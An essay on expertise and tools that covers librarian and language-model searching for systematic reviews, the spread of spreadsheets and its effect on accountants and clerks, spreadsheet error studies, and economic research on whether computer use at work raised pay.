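The case for using an expert searcher is now strongest in systematic reviews, which try to find every study on a narrow question, such as whether a drug works, and weigh them together. Finding ten of 20 relevant articles would be a bad result here, because the missing ten might change the answer. *A Collection of Systematic Reviews in Computer Science* (2026) points out that reviewers can rarely recover a study that the initial search missed. Specialist librarians can spend weeks on a single query, according to *Reassessing Large Language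 Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2025).

Several leading guides to systematic reviews recommend having a librarian on the team, as *Librarians and information specialists as methodological peer-reviewers* notes. Most teams seem to do without one. *The effect of librarian involvement on the quality of systematic reviews* (Schellinger, Sewell and colleagues, 2021) examined 913 reviews in dentistry. Only 2.5% had a librarian as a co-author, and only 9% mentioned a librarian at all. Many researchers apparently consider their own searching good enough, even for reviews whose purpose is to be complete.

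*Use of Recommended Search Strategies in Systematic Reviews* cites several studies that found errors in published searches. *Effect of librarian collaboration on otolaryngology systematic review and meta-analysis quality* compared 88 reviews that involved librarians with 417 that didn't. The reviews involving librarians had more reproducible searches, and 82% of them used a reporting checklist or similar tool, compared with 61% of the others. But they were no more likely to search at least three databases or to look for unpublished and other hard-to-find material. Some of the differences could exist because teams that ask a librarian for help are probably more careful anyway.

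A randomised trial, *Improving peer review of systematic reviews and related review types* (2025), avoids that problem. Three medical journals randomly assigned 400 manuscripts either to ordinary peer review or to peer review with a librarian also invited as a reviewer. Among the manuscripts that came back revised, the searches in the two groups were about equally well reported and equally prone to bias. The journals rejected more manuscripts in the librarian group, 98 against 70. The trial tested librarians only as reviewers of finished searches, which is a much smaller role than designing them. Neither study counted the relevant articles that a search had missed, which is the most direct measure of a searcher's skill.

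### Can a language model write the search?

Wang and colleagues asked ten language models to write search queries for about 70 medical reviews and compared the results with those of the original expert queries. The experts' queries found an average of 84% of the relevant studies (their *recall*), and 2% of their results were relevant (their *precision*). The model with the highest recall, OpenAI's o1, found 65% of the relevant studies, with a precision of 11%.

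If those averages held for a review with 100 relevant studies, the expert's query would return about 4,000 records, including 84 of the relevant studies, and o1's would return about 600, including 65. A busy cardiologist would much prefer o1's shorter list, but a team that needs every study would have to use the expert's and spend weeks reading it.

The results also depended heavily on how people used the models. With the same simple prompt and the same version of GPT-3.5, an earlier team got a recall of 8% and Wang and colleagues got 34%. One reason is that the earlier team hadn't checked for malformed queries, many of which retrieved nothing. Wang and colleagues had the model retry up to 20 times until it produced a query that worked.

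Nasser and colleagues went further and built the librarian's method into a chain of prompts. The model identifies the parts of the question, turns them into concepts, lists synonyms and only then writes the query. Using GPT-4o-mini, a small model, the chain reached an average recall of 87% on 81 reviews, while asking the larger GPT-4o directly for a query gave 10%. This is another case of absorption, since a user of the chain doesn't need to know the method. But the test was generous, because the model worked from the titles and abstracts of the finished reviews, which a librarian starting a new review wouldn't have. Nasser and colleagues also left out searches with more than 1,000 results and didn't measure precision, so the chain's queries may have returned huge numbers of irrelevant results.

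Most people would skip the query and ask a chatbot for the studies. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, tried this in July 2026 with questions from 20 new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews of medical evidence. On average, GPT-5.5 found 63% of the studies that Cochrane's reviewers had included, Claude Sonnet 5 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 17%. The prompt mattered much less than the choice of chatbot. Users who introduced themselves as researchers got 43% of the studies on average, and those who said they were patients got 36%. The chatbots also favoured large studies, a bias that a query made of words and headings doesn't have. Liu and colleagues tested ordinary chat rather than the slower "deep research" modes, which might well have found more.

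*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a survey of earlier studies, cites evaluations in which models could write the search syntax but weren't reliable enough to do the searching for a systematic review on their own. AI can still help with less exhaustive searches. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) was written largely by hand, but its researchers used an AI agent to search PubMed and the web, and said this was where they gained most. The agent organised and summarised the papers, then went back to look for evidence and counterarguments for each section. This is mediated searching with software as the intermediary, though the researchers still chose which papers to use and read every one they cited.

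## Who gained from spreadsheets?

Medical librarians lost most of their searching work once the software was easy enough for others to use. Accountants had reason to expect something similar in 1979, when a program for personal computers began to do a day's arithmetic in seconds. But the number of accountants in the United States went up. Most of the evidence suggests that the people who gained were those who already knew accounting and picked up the software quickly, rather than those who were only good at spreadsheets.

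### What VisiCalc changed

A spreadsheet used to be a large sheet of ledger paper. The rows were items such as rent or wages, and the columns were months. The accountant added up the rows and columns and copied the totals onto larger sheets. In Goldstein's radio report *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, the Boston accountant Allen Sneider recalls that changing one figure could take a whole day of erasing and recalculating.

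In 1978 Dan Bricklin, a former programmer studying at Harvard Business School, watched a professor redo sums on a blackboard and wished that changing one number would update the others. He and his friend Bob Frankston wrote VisiCalc, which went on sale for the Apple II in October 1979. Sneider became its first registered owner. An accounting professor had begun putting spreadsheets on mainframes in 1961, according to Power's *A Brief History of Spreadsheets*, but managers usually had to ask a data-processing department for anything they wanted from one.

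Each cell in VisiCalc could hold either a number or a formula that referred to other cells. Suppose a shop has a $100,000 loan at 15% interest and earns $40,000 a year before interest. One cell holds the interest rate. Another multiplies the rate by the loan to get $15,000 of interest, and a third subtracts this from $40,000 to get a profit of $25,000. If the owner changes the rate to 18%, VisiCalc automatically updates the interest to $18,000 and the profit to $22,000. On paper, someone would have to find and redo every figure that depended on the rate.

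This made it quick to ask "what if?" The journalist Steven Levy (1984) met people who did so all day. Don Jackson, an accountant in Cincinnati with 40 to 50 clients, used to redo a whole sheet when a client wondered what would happen if interest rates rose from 15% to 18%. The work took 20 hours by hand and 15 minutes with a spreadsheet. If Jackson's clients had asked only the same questions as before, this work would have taken him one hour for every 80 it used to take.

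But they asked for more, and some of what they asked for had hardly existed. One of Sneider's clients was thinking of paying $12 million for a factory that made artificial turf. The two of them built a model of the factory in which they could add a production line, raise wages or change the mortgage rate, and see what happened to the business. Few clients would have paid for that in days of erasing. (This one didn't buy the factory. He went into business buying and selling spreadsheet templates.)

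For a while, people who had the software could also profit from others not knowing what it did. Levy heard of an accountant who finished a rush job in an hour or two, left it on his desk for two days, then sent it off and was highly praised for working overtime. This only works while clients think the job takes two days. By 1984 Frankston had noticed that people who would once have guessed now felt obliged to do the calculations.

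### The missing clerks and the extra accountants

The most repeated figures about spreadsheets are that the United States has 400,000 fewer accounting clerks and 600,000 more accountants than in 1980. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* gives both figures and credits the Planet Money podcast. Goldstein, who worked on the podcast, says in his radio report that clerks lost jobs and accountants gained them, but gives no numbers. Neither source cites the underlying data, so the claim needs to be checked against other evidence.

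The figure for clerks is plausible. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) use census data to estimate that the number of bookkeepers and accounting and auditing clerks fell by about 510,000, from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018.

The figure for accountants is harder to check and may mean less than it seems to. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* reports that the US has 1.6 million accountants, 340,000 fewer than five years earlier. That implies a peak of about 1.9 million, and so roughly 1.3 million in 1980 if the podcast's figure is right. Total US employment grew by about half between 1980 and the mid-2010s, so a profession of 1.3 million that kept pace would have added about 650,000 people, with or without spreadsheets. By this rough estimate, accountants held their share of the workforce while clerks lost most of theirs. The later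 fall of 340,000 would have erased more than half of the gain cited in the podcast.

Occupational categories can also mislead. If a company retitles its senior clerk as an accountant, the statistics show one fewer clerk and one more accountant, even if the work is the same. Data series also differ in whom they include. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* series puts bookkeeping clerks at 1.11 million in 2000, the same as Autor and Thompson's figure for 2018, but it covers only full-time employees. Comparing it with the 1980 total would wrongly suggest that nearly all of the fall had happened by 2000. The full-time series itself fell from 1.13 million in 2001 to 978,000 in 2003, more than 20 years after VisiCalc.

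Spreadsheets probably weren't the main cause of the clerks' job losses, because clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, which is work more for accounting software than for spreadsheets. The number of accountants also depends on which careers students want. According to Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter, accounting majors fell from 22% of US undergraduate business graduates in 1990 to 14% in 2021, while finance majors rose from 10% to 16%. Some of those finance graduates now work in jobs that, as the BBC points out, barely existed before people could try out scenarios on a screen. They may be among the people who gained the most from spreadsheets, but they aren't included in the counts of clerks or accountants.

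### Which part of the job disappeared

Autor and Thompson have a better explanation of why similar software can raise one group's pay and lower another's. Most jobs combine tasks that need a lot of training with tasks that need little. The expert tasks keep pay higher because people who can't do them can't take the job. If automation removes the inexpert tasks, workers spend more time on the expert ones, so pay rises but fewer people qualify. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do what is left, so pay falls and employment grows.

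The paper's main example compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both jobs. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping but still handled problems that required knowledge of accounts. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and flagging items that had fallen below a government support price, but still counted, stocked and weighed goods.

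| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks earned more than accounting clerks in 1980, but by 2018 they earned about a third less, after adjusting for inflation. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) describe accounting clerks' work as having become "more selective, more specialized, and better paid".

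A pattern in two occupations could easily be a coincidence, so the 2025 paper covers 303. Autor and Thompson took official descriptions of each job's tasks from 1977 and 2018 and used a language model to compare their meanings and identify which tasks had gone and which were new. They then scored how expert each task was by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. This measure is crude, and gives a low score to the physicist's task "Devises procedures for physical testing of materials" because all the words are common. But occupations with higher scores do pay more, even when their workers have similar education.

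In occupations whose score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade, pay grew about 1.8% more than in otherwise similar occupations, and employment grew about 5% less. (Electricians score about 1.3 standard deviations higher than proofreaders.) A simple fall in demand would not explain this pattern, because it should lower both pay and employment. Autor and Thompson also predicted the changes from how expert each job's routine tasks had been in 1977, before personal computers spread. Pay rose, relative to other jobs, where losing the routine tasks would leave more expert work, and fell where it would leave less.

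This is fairly good evidence that the mechanism exists, though not that it dominates. Changes in expertise explain only about 4% of the differences in pay growth that remain after allowing for the broad type of occupation and the number of tasks. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen just because employers needed fewer of them once each could do more.

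Clerks' average pay may also have risen partly because lower-paid clerks lost their jobs. Take three clerks who earn $10, $12 and $17 an hour, an average of $13. If the lowest-paid clerk loses her job, the average rises to $14.50, although nobody has had a raise. Autor and Thompson looked for this effect. Their results suggest that both the mix of workers and the pay for the same worker changed, but they couldn't separate the two with any confidence.

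### Did it pay to know the software or the accounting?

None of this evidence measures who was good at spreadsheets. The effect depended on what workers still had to know after computers took over the routine tasks, which for accounting clerks was accounting. The early stories fit this explanation. Sneider was a partner in a national firm when Levy met him, and his clients wanted his view on whether to buy a factory. Someone who knew every VisiCalc command but nothing about mortgages or inventories couldn't have built that model.

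In one case, though, knowing the software clearly did make the difference. The chief financial officer of the Connecticut Mutual insurance company wanted some information that his experts had trouble providing. He took an Apple and a copy of VisiCalc home for the weekend, and on Monday he showed them how he had got it himself. A colleague told Levy that he had "out-teched them". The experts presumably knew at least as much about insurance as he did. But they all came to learn VisiCalc the following week, so his lead was short.

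The episode is a small example of a *supply response*, in which people learn a skill that pays or drop one that doesn't, and so change the skill's pay premium. The response was fast because, as with Nadia and Ruth, the tool took days to learn, compared with years for the business.

Accounting knowledge did not always protect people, though. Many of the clerks who lost their jobs knew quite a lot about keeping accounts, but they knew the parts that a computer could do.

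### The colleague who knew how to do it

Even after everyone in an office had a spreadsheet program, some people were much better with it than others. To see how this worked in practice, Hewlett-Packard researchers Nardi and Miller (1991) interviewed 11 spreadsheet users and went through their spreadsheets with them, collecting about 350 pages of transcripts for *Twinkling lights and nested loops*. They found that nearly all the spreadsheets were joint efforts, though they had expected people to work alone.

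Most users knew very little of the software. They normally used fewer than ten functions, and a beginner could build something useful after a few hours. When they got stuck, they asked colleagues whom Nardi and Miller call *local developers*, who had substantial experience with some programs and often didn't mind reading the manual. Gantt and Nardi (1992), in *Gardeners and Gurus*, found the same arrangement among users of design software. There too, the local developer was a fellow specialist in the work rather than a professional programmer.

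Jeremy, the chief financial officer of an equipment manufacturer, was one of these experts. He had taught himself to write macros (stored sequences of commands) and thought he was inventing something until a programmer told him it was programming. He gave macros and templates to Laura, the company's controller, and her staff of eight. He also adjusted Laura's budget estimates because he knew more about what a realistic budget looked like. Ray, who managed a finance department, made templates for his staff too, but had a programmer write the macros because he considered forecasting his real work.

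Nardi and Miller describe the help between colleagues as informal and spontaneous. Helping wasn't a paid role, and people asked how to do something they had seen in someone else's spreadsheet. A survey of Jeremy's company might still have found that its best spreadsheet user was among its best-paid employees, but he was also the chief financial officer and had a Harvard MBA. Crediting his salary to his macros would clearly mistake selection for an effect of spreadsheet skill.

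Local experts may have been worth far more to their employers than they were paid for their expertise. If Jeremy's templates saved each of Laura's eight staff an hour a week, they saved a full day's work every week. But the staff could use a template without him once he had handed it over, so he would have had little leverage to ask for more money. It was easier to charge strangers. Ray's programmer wrote macros as part of a job in customer support, and John Lacher, an accountant in Ohio, was selling spreadsheet advice by email in 1997. Nardi and Miller had only 11 informants, so we can't tell from their work how common any of this was.

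### Fast and wrong

So far, being good at spreadsheets has mostly meant being able to build them, but that doesn't guarantee correct answers. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) collected audits of 367 spreadsheets that organisations were using. Auditors found errors in 24% of them overall, but in 91% of the 54 audited in 1997 or later, when methods were generally better. In laboratory experiments with about 1,000 people, 51% of the spreadsheets contained errors, although most had only 25 to 50 cells.

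A little carelessness is enough to produce rates this high. If someone gets 1% of cells wrong, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a spreadsheet of 100 cells has no mistakes is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If they get 2% wrong, the chance falls to 13%. A person can therefore get nearly every cell right and still usually produce a wrong total.

Experience may well reduce spreadsheet errors, but it doesn't eliminate them. Panko and a colleague gave the same simple task to undergraduates, to MBA students with little experience of building spreadsheets, and to MBA students with at least 250 hours of it. They found errors in 35% of the spreadsheets in each of the first two groups and 24% in the third, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The experienced group also got about half as many cells wrong as the others. But that group had only 17 people, so 24%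 means four spreadsheets, and a larger study might have shown that experience reduces errors.

People were also bad at knowing when they had made a mistake. In another experiment, the typical participant thought there was a 10% chance of an error in their spreadsheet, but 86% had made one. When the researchers asked who thought they were among the 14% who had made no errors, well over half raised their hands.

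Nardi and Miller were less worried because they thought laboratory results could give a misleading picture of real offices, where people look hard for the errors that could do damage and managers check their staff's work. Laura, for example, checked her budget for "reasonableness" by asking whether the bottom line made sense and whether she could explain any odd jumps. Panko calls this sort of check a "whiskey cure", a popular remedy that does little for the illness. Even people who inspect a spreadsheet cell by cell find only about half of the errors when they work alone, and experienced developers do no better.

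Working together seems to reduce errors, as Nardi and Miller would expect, but it isn't clear by how much. In one of Panko's experiments, 86% of people working alone made an error, compared with 27% of groups of three. An earlier experiment found a much smaller difference, 79% for individuals and 64% for groups of four. *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets* (2008) concluded from earlier research that nobody could yet accurately estimate the damage spreadsheet errors do in real companies, partly because researchers didn't agree on what counted as an error rather than poor practice.

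Preventing different kinds of errors takes different knowledge. Pointing a formula at the wrong cell is a mistake in using the spreadsheet. The economists Carmen Reinhart and Ken Rogoff left several countries out of an influential paper because a formula stopped five cells short, and knowing more economics would not have prevented that. Using the wrong formula, or leaving out a cost that should be in the model, usually comes from not understanding the business. These errors are also the hardest to find, because every cell may work as its author intended.

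### From VisiCalc to Lotus to Excel

Many early users had to change programs twice. Lotus 1-2-3 came out in January 1983 and was outselling VisiCalc by October, according to *Major Markets*, a history of the software market. Lotus bought VisiCalc and withdrew it in 1985. Microsoft brought Excel to the PC in late 1987, and by 1992 PC World's readers ranked it above 1-2-3. Someone who became an expert on VisiCalc in 1980 could have been two programs behind by 1992.

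Much of what they knew was still useful. All three programs had the same grid of numbered rows and lettered columns, and Nardi and Miller found that the formula languages of most spreadsheet products differed only in small details. By 1997, Lacher's *The Power of Spreadsheets* could usually describe a feature once for both Excel and 1-2-3. Lotus's "Backsolver" and Excel's "Goal Seek", for instance, both worked backwards from a desired result. Sneider's knowledge of mortgages and factories didn't depend on the program.

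Knowing 1-2-3's menus by heart, however, was a skill almost entirely specific to that program. In 1990 a federal judge, ruling in favour of Lotus against the maker of a cheaper imitation, found that the arrangement of the menus wasn't essential to the idea of an electronic spreadsheet. The commands could have been named and ordered in countless other ways.

Users with the most tool-specific skill had the most to lose by switching spreadsheets, mainly because of their macros. Early macros were mostly recorded keystrokes, so they worked only in a program that responded to the same keys. *Major Markets* describes business users as reluctant to switch to a spreadsheet that couldn't run their old macros. Jeremy would have had to rewrite his, while a colleague who only added up columns could have switched in an afternoon.

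New versions also automated some tasks that had required expert skills. In 1991, many of the users Nardi and Miller studied complained of having to trace formulas with pencil and paper. By 1997, Excel could draw coloured lines between related cells after a double click. Lacher also describes adding a regression line, a statistical estimate of a trend, with a couple of clicks. But he warns that future sales don't always follow past ones, so users still had to judge whether the trend was meaningful.

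### What employers offered for it

Job advertisements might show whether employers pay more for spreadsheet skill itself, but there seem to be no good figures that hold the rest of the job constant. Autor and Thompson's figures are for whole occupations, and economists who studied computers and pay usually asked about computers in general.

Comparing average advertised pay would not show how much Excel skills are worth, because the jobs differ. If advertisements that mention Excel offer $30 an hour, mostly for financial analysts, and the others offer $20, mostly for shop assistants, the $10 gap is mainly the difference between those two jobs. A better comparison would use advertisements for bookkeepers in the same city with the same experience. If those that mention Excel offer $20.50 and the rest offer $20, the premium is at most 50 cents, and even this could exist because larger employers,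 which may pay more, list more requirements. This comparison also becomes less informative as the skill spreads, because employers who assume that every bookkeeper can use a spreadsheet may not mention it, as may have happened with librarians and online searching.

Any pay premium for knowing the basics was probably small and must have had little time to grow. Americans were on course to buy more than a million spreadsheet programs in 1984, and by then Harvard Business School required all its students to be proficient with them. Advanced users may have done better, since most people never learned to write macros. But the ones we know most about, such as Jeremy and Ray, already had senior jobs in finance, so we can't tell from their pay what the macros were worth.

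## Did people who used computers at work earn more because of it?

In October 1984 and October 1989, the US government's Current Population Survey asked workers whether they used a computer at work. It also recorded the earnings of about 13,000 of them each time. Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, used this data to test whether computer users earned more than similar workers who didn't use one, and whether the computer was the reason. The survey counted everything from typing letters to programming as using a computer, and it didn't measure how well workers did any of it.

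College graduates in the US earned 38% more than high-school graduates in 1979 and 55% more in 1989. Economists disagreed about why the gap had grown, and a pay gain from using computers could help explain it. Krueger estimated that the spread of computers could account for between a third and a half of the rise in the financial return to education from 1984 to 1989.

### From 38% to 14%

Krueger used a *wage regression*, which estimates how pay differs with one characteristic of workers while holding others constant. His equation was:

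ln Wᵢ = Xᵢβ + αCᵢ + εᵢ

Wᵢ is the hourly wage of worker i, and ln is the natural logarithm, which lets us read pay differences as percentages. Xᵢ is a list of facts about the worker, such as years of education, and β gives the difference in pay that goes with each. Cᵢ is 1 if the worker uses a computer at work and 0 if not. Krueger wanted to estimate α, the difference in log pay between users and non-users who are alike in everything on the list. The last term, εᵢ, is everything else that affects pay, such as talent, ambition or a generous employer.

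Before controlling for any other differences between workers, α was 0.325 in 1989, which means that computer users earned 38% more per hour than everyone else (e^0.325 ≈ 1.384). This was partly because they had more education. Among workers with a college degree, 58% used a computer, compared with 29% of those who had stopped at high school. The premium fell to 21% once Krueger controlled for education, experience, sex, race, marriage, union membership, region and a few other factors. It fell to 18% when he also controlled for broad type of occupation, to 14% when he used 44 narrower occupations instead, and to 11% when he added industry.

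Krueger wasn't sure he should control for occupation. If a shop assistant learns word processing and gets a better-paid office job, her raise is a reward for computer skill, but a comparison within occupations leaves it out. He also recognised that the steady fall in the premium was a warning. If the things he could measure explained so much of the premium, things he couldn't measure might explain more.

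### Krueger's case for the computer

Krueger tentatively concluded that using a computer raised pay by 10 to 15%. Employers would probably give computers first to the workers who could do most with them, and those workers might have earned more anyway. One of his arguments was that a premium caused by this selection should shrink as computers spread to more ordinary workers. But between 1984 and 1989, the share of workers using computers rose from 25% to 37%, and the premium within broad occupations rose slightly, from 15% to 18%.

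A premium for a scarce skill should also shrink as more people learn it. Krueger explained that this one hadn't because employers' demand for the skill had grown even faster than the supply, though he admitted that figures for only two years would fit almost any story about supply and demand. He expected the premium to fall eventually, since over half of American students were already learning about computers at school. *Computing Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Krueger, 1997) found that 47% of workers used computers in 1993, and that the premium, before allowing for occupation, was about 23% that year, up from 21% in 1989.

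Krueger also checked whether people who used computers at work earned more only because they were abler workers. If so, people who used computers at home should also have earned more. People who used one only at home earned about 7% more than people who used none, while those who used one only at work earned about 18% more. In another survey, of young people whose education ended with high school, the premium for using a computer at work was about 11%, and it hardly changed when he accounted for their test scores, grades and parents' education.

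Krueger's most direct evidence came from secretaries. In 1989, those who used computers earned 9% more than those who didn't, up from 6% in 1984. He also telephoned temporary employment agencies in four cities, and 83 of them answered at least some of his questions. On average, they estimated that a secretary with computer skills typically earned $12.77 an hour and an otherwise identical secretary without them earned $9.14, a difference of 40%. Most agencies also trained people to use computers before placing them, almost always at the agency's expense, even though the trainees were free to leave.

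Krueger took the free training as a sign that the skill was valuable. But it also suggests that the skill was cheap to teach, and if so, a 40% pay difference should have attracted enough learners to shrink the gap fairly quickly. The 40% figure came from the agencies' impressions rather than payroll records, and it was several times the premium for secretaries in the government survey.

### The same result for pencils

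DiNardo and Pischke (1996), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, ran the same kind of regression on three surveys of West German workers, from 1979, 1985/86 and 1991/92, with almost 30,000 people in each. The computer premium was similar to the American one, rising from 11% in the first survey to 17% in the last. But the German surveys also covered other tools, so DiNardo and Pischke could put each of those into the equation in place of the computer. In 1985/86 they got these results:

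| At work, the person uses | Pay difference, allowing for personal characteristics | Also allowing for detailed occupation |
|---|---|---|
| A computer | +16% | +8% |
| A calculator | +13% | +6% |
| A telephone | +12% | +6% |
| A pen or pencil | +11% | +6% |
| A chair (works mostly sitting down) | +10% | +4% |
| Hand tools, such as a hammer | −9% | not reported |

(The percentages are α times 100, an approximation that is close enough for differences of this size.) The other two surveys gave similar results. Across all three, the premiums for calculators, telephones, pencils and sitting ranged from about 9% to 14%, while people who used hand tools earned roughly 10% less than people who didn't.

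Employers don't pay extra for the ability to use a pencil, because practically everyone has it, and owning a hammer doesn't make a carpenter worse at the job. Pencils, telephones and chairs go with office work, which tends to pay better than the manual work that hammers go with. Some of the premium for pencils remained even within detailed occupations, so the people who wrote things down at work must have differed from their colleagues in some way that the surveys didn't measure, perhaps in ability or seniority. DiNardo and Pischke doubt that a researcher would notice from the regression results if an assistant pulled the data on pencils by mistake instead of the data on computers.

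This doesn't prove that computers had no effect on pay. It does mean that Krueger's method could find a premium for computers whether or not they had an effect, so the premium by itself is poor evidence. (Comparisons of internet users with non-users, or of job advertisements that do and don't mention AI, are open to the same objection.)

Some of DiNardo and Pischke's own results are more favorable to Krueger. When they put all the tools into one regression for 1985/86, the computer had the largest premium, at about 10%, while the premium for pencils fell to 3%. They suggest that a computer may just be a better marker of a well-paid worker than a pencil is. Among Krueger's young high-school graduates, they found that using a calculator at work was associated with only about 2% higher pay, a fifth of the premium for a computer. The pencil problem was clear in Germany, but in 1996 it was less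 clear how far it applied to the United States.

### How selection can make a premium grow

Selection can produce a rising premium even while a tool is spreading, which Krueger had thought unlikely. Suppose that computers have no effect on anyone's pay. Of 100 workers, 50 are very capable and earn $15 an hour, and the other 50 are less capable and earn $10. The survey records who uses a computer but not who is capable.

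At first, 25 people use computers, 20 of them very capable and five less so. The users earn $14 on average and the non-users earn $12, a premium of 17%. Five years later, nobody has had a raise, but 40 people use computers, 34 of them very capable and six less so. The users now earn $14.25 on average and the non-users earn $11.33, a premium of 26%.

Krueger's argument assumed that later users would be more ordinary than earlier ones. In this example nearly all the new users are very capable, and DiNardo and Pischke think something similar happened in the 1980s. Specialists had been the main users of mainframes, but personal computers then reached managers and other well-paid staff. In Germany, computer use grew much faster among highly educated workers than among others. American employers were also paying more for skill of every kind by the end of the decade, which would raise the wage premium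 for anything associated with skill, including computer use.

Employers might also give computers to well-paid workers for reasons unrelated to ability. Suppose a computer costs $2,000 a year and saves any worker 100 hours. It is worth buying for a worker paid $30 an hour, whose saved time is worth $3,000, but not for one paid $15, whose saved time is worth $1,500. Borghans and ter Weel (2011), in *Computers, skills and wages*, found some support for this idea in Britain, where workers' wages and tasks had more influence than their skills on whether they used a computer.

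DiNardo and Pischke also questioned some of Krueger's other evidence. They suggested that people with computers at home earned more partly because higher earners could more easily afford one. Among the young high-school graduates, those who used a video recorder at home earned about 4% more, presumably not because watching videos is a valuable skill. Krueger had also found that pay rose faster in occupations where computer use grew faster, but this pattern disappeared once DiNardo and Pischke allowed for how educated each occupation's workers had been in 1984.

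### Paying people for a skill they don't use

If employers compete for a scarce skill, they should have to pay for it even in jobs that don't need it. For example, if a clerk can program but works in an office with no computer, and other firms would pay her more for that skill, her employer has to match them or lose her. For workers with the same skills, then, having a computer on the desk should make no difference to pay.

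DiNardo and Pischke could test this with the 1979 German survey because it covered computer skills as well as computer use. About 16% of workers had computer skills, but nearly two thirds of those didn't use a computer at work. When the regression included both, computer skills were associated with 12% higher pay and computer use with only 4%. Among workers in the same detailed occupation, the premium was about 6% for skills and practically zero for use.

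So far, this is what we should expect if employers were paying for a scarce skill. But it is odd that the clerk's employer would match the other firms' offers. An office with no computer gains nothing from her programming, so it would do better to replace her with someone cheaper, unless she is also unusually good at her actual work. People who had learned to use computers by 1979 may have been more enterprising than most, and employers may have been paying for that. If that explains the premium for people who knew about computers but didn't use them, it could easily explain the premium for those who did. People who used pencils at work also still earned about 11% more after DiNardo and Pischke allowed for computer knowledge.

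The young American high-school graduates showed the opposite pattern. Those who used a computer earned more, but knowing how to use software or write programs wasn't associated with higher pay. DiNardo and Pischke suspect that these workers, only two to four years out of school, hadn't yet found jobs that rewarded their skills. They may be right, but the test's two results still conflict.

### Two years of school for a few weeks of training

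In *Computers and the Wage Structure*, Handel found Krueger's estimates implausibly large for the skill in question. In 1989, a year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% higher pay, and using a computer with about 19% (both figures are regression coefficients multiplied by 100). Using a computer therefore went with as much extra pay as two and a half years of school. Handel suspected that most people could learn what they needed within weeks. If employers paid that much for it, students should have been leaving college in large numbers to take short computer courses.

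Handel also filled the gap in the American evidence, using a January 1991 government survey that covered eight tasks, including using a computer, reading letters, using forms, writing reports and doing arithmetic. Each task was associated with much higher pay, and computer use wasn't exceptional. People who read or used letters every day earned about 30% more than similar people who never did. When Handel put all eight tasks into one regression, the premium for using a computer fell from about 21% to 13%. Adding controls for occupation, industry, time in the job and training reduced it to just under 7%.

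This final figure could be too low. If a computer leads someone to write more reports, and the reports earn them a raise, comparing people who write equally often misses that part of the computer's effect. Handel acknowledges the problem but thinks 7% may still be too high, because the survey didn't cover workers' ability or their employers' size and profits.

Workers in the 1991 survey also rated their own computer skills, which comes closer than anything in Krueger's data to measuring how good they were with computers. The 21% or so who said their skills weren't good enough for their job earned no less than similar workers who were satisfied with theirs. Computer training from an employer didn't go with higher pay either, although management training and other technical training did. More than a fifth of the answers were missing, and people can be poor judges of their own skill, as Panko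 found with spreadsheet errors. Still, it is hard to see why a valuable skill would show no relation to pay.

Handel's explanation is that most people needed only good typing and a handful of commands. Companies that sold difficult software lost customers to competitors with easier products, so users didn't have to do all the adapting.

### Following the same workers

Researchers can avoid much of the selection problem by comparing each worker's pay before and after they get a computer. In the example of the 100 workers, a very capable worker earns $15 an hour both before and after, so the comparison would correctly show no effect.

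Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz (1999), in *New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection*, used French data that linked workers to their employers. Computer users earned 15 to 20% more than non-users, much as in the United States, but they had already earned more before they got computers. The computers themselves added only about 2%. An earlier version of the paper, *New Technologies, Wages and Worker Selection*, estimated that computers added at most 4%, even allowing for errors in the data. Entorf and Kramarz (1997), in *Does Unmeasured Ability Explain the Higher Wages of New Technology Workers*, likewise found that the workers using new technology were abler. They also found that each year of experience with it added about 1% to pay, so workers may have been rewarded somewhat for learning to use it well.

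Studies that follow the same workers over time usually combine people who start using a computer with people who stop. Employers rarely cut someone's pay because they have stopped, so this pulls the estimated premium towards zero. In *Which Workers Gain Upon Adopting a Computer?*, Zoghi and Pabilonia (2006) used Canadian data from 1999 to 2002 and found a premium of 1.4% with the usual method. They then looked only at workers who didn't use a computer in the first year, and found that pay grew about 3.4% more for those who had started by the next year than for those who hadn't. The difference fell to 3.0% when they allowed for promotions and changes of occupation, and rose to 3.6% when they also compared people within the same workplace.

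The average hid large differences between workers:

- New users with a bachelor's degree gained about 9% and those with an advanced degree about 13%, compared with similarly educated people who didn't start using a computer. Those with no more than a high-school education gained nothing significant.
- Managers and professionals gained over 9%.
- People who mainly used their new computer for data analysis gained 13%, and those who mainly used it for word processing gained 6%. Those who mainly used it for email and the web had no significant gain.

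These differences suggest that employers were mostly paying for complementary knowledge, as they seem to have done with spreadsheets. Selection may still explain part of the gains, since a graduate whose career is advancing quickly may get a computer and a raise in the same year without one causing the other. Zoghi and Pabilonia allow for promotions, which removes the most obvious cases, but not those where someone gets a raise for good work in the same job.

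The workers studied were also late to start using computers. By 1999, 62% of Canadian employees already used one at work, so these results can't show how much someone gained by starting in 1984, when the skill was scarcer and the machines were harder to use.

### Using a computer and using it well

Nearly all of this evidence compares people who use a computer with people who don't, so even a perfect estimate of the wage premium for computer use wouldn't measure the value of skill. Borghans and ter Weel (2003), in *Are Computer Skills the New Basic Skills?*, tried to separate the two with a 1997 survey of British employees. They compared people who used computers in similar ways but with different levels of skill. The more effective users earned hardly any more than the others, but people who were better at writing documents or doing mathematical analysis did earn more.

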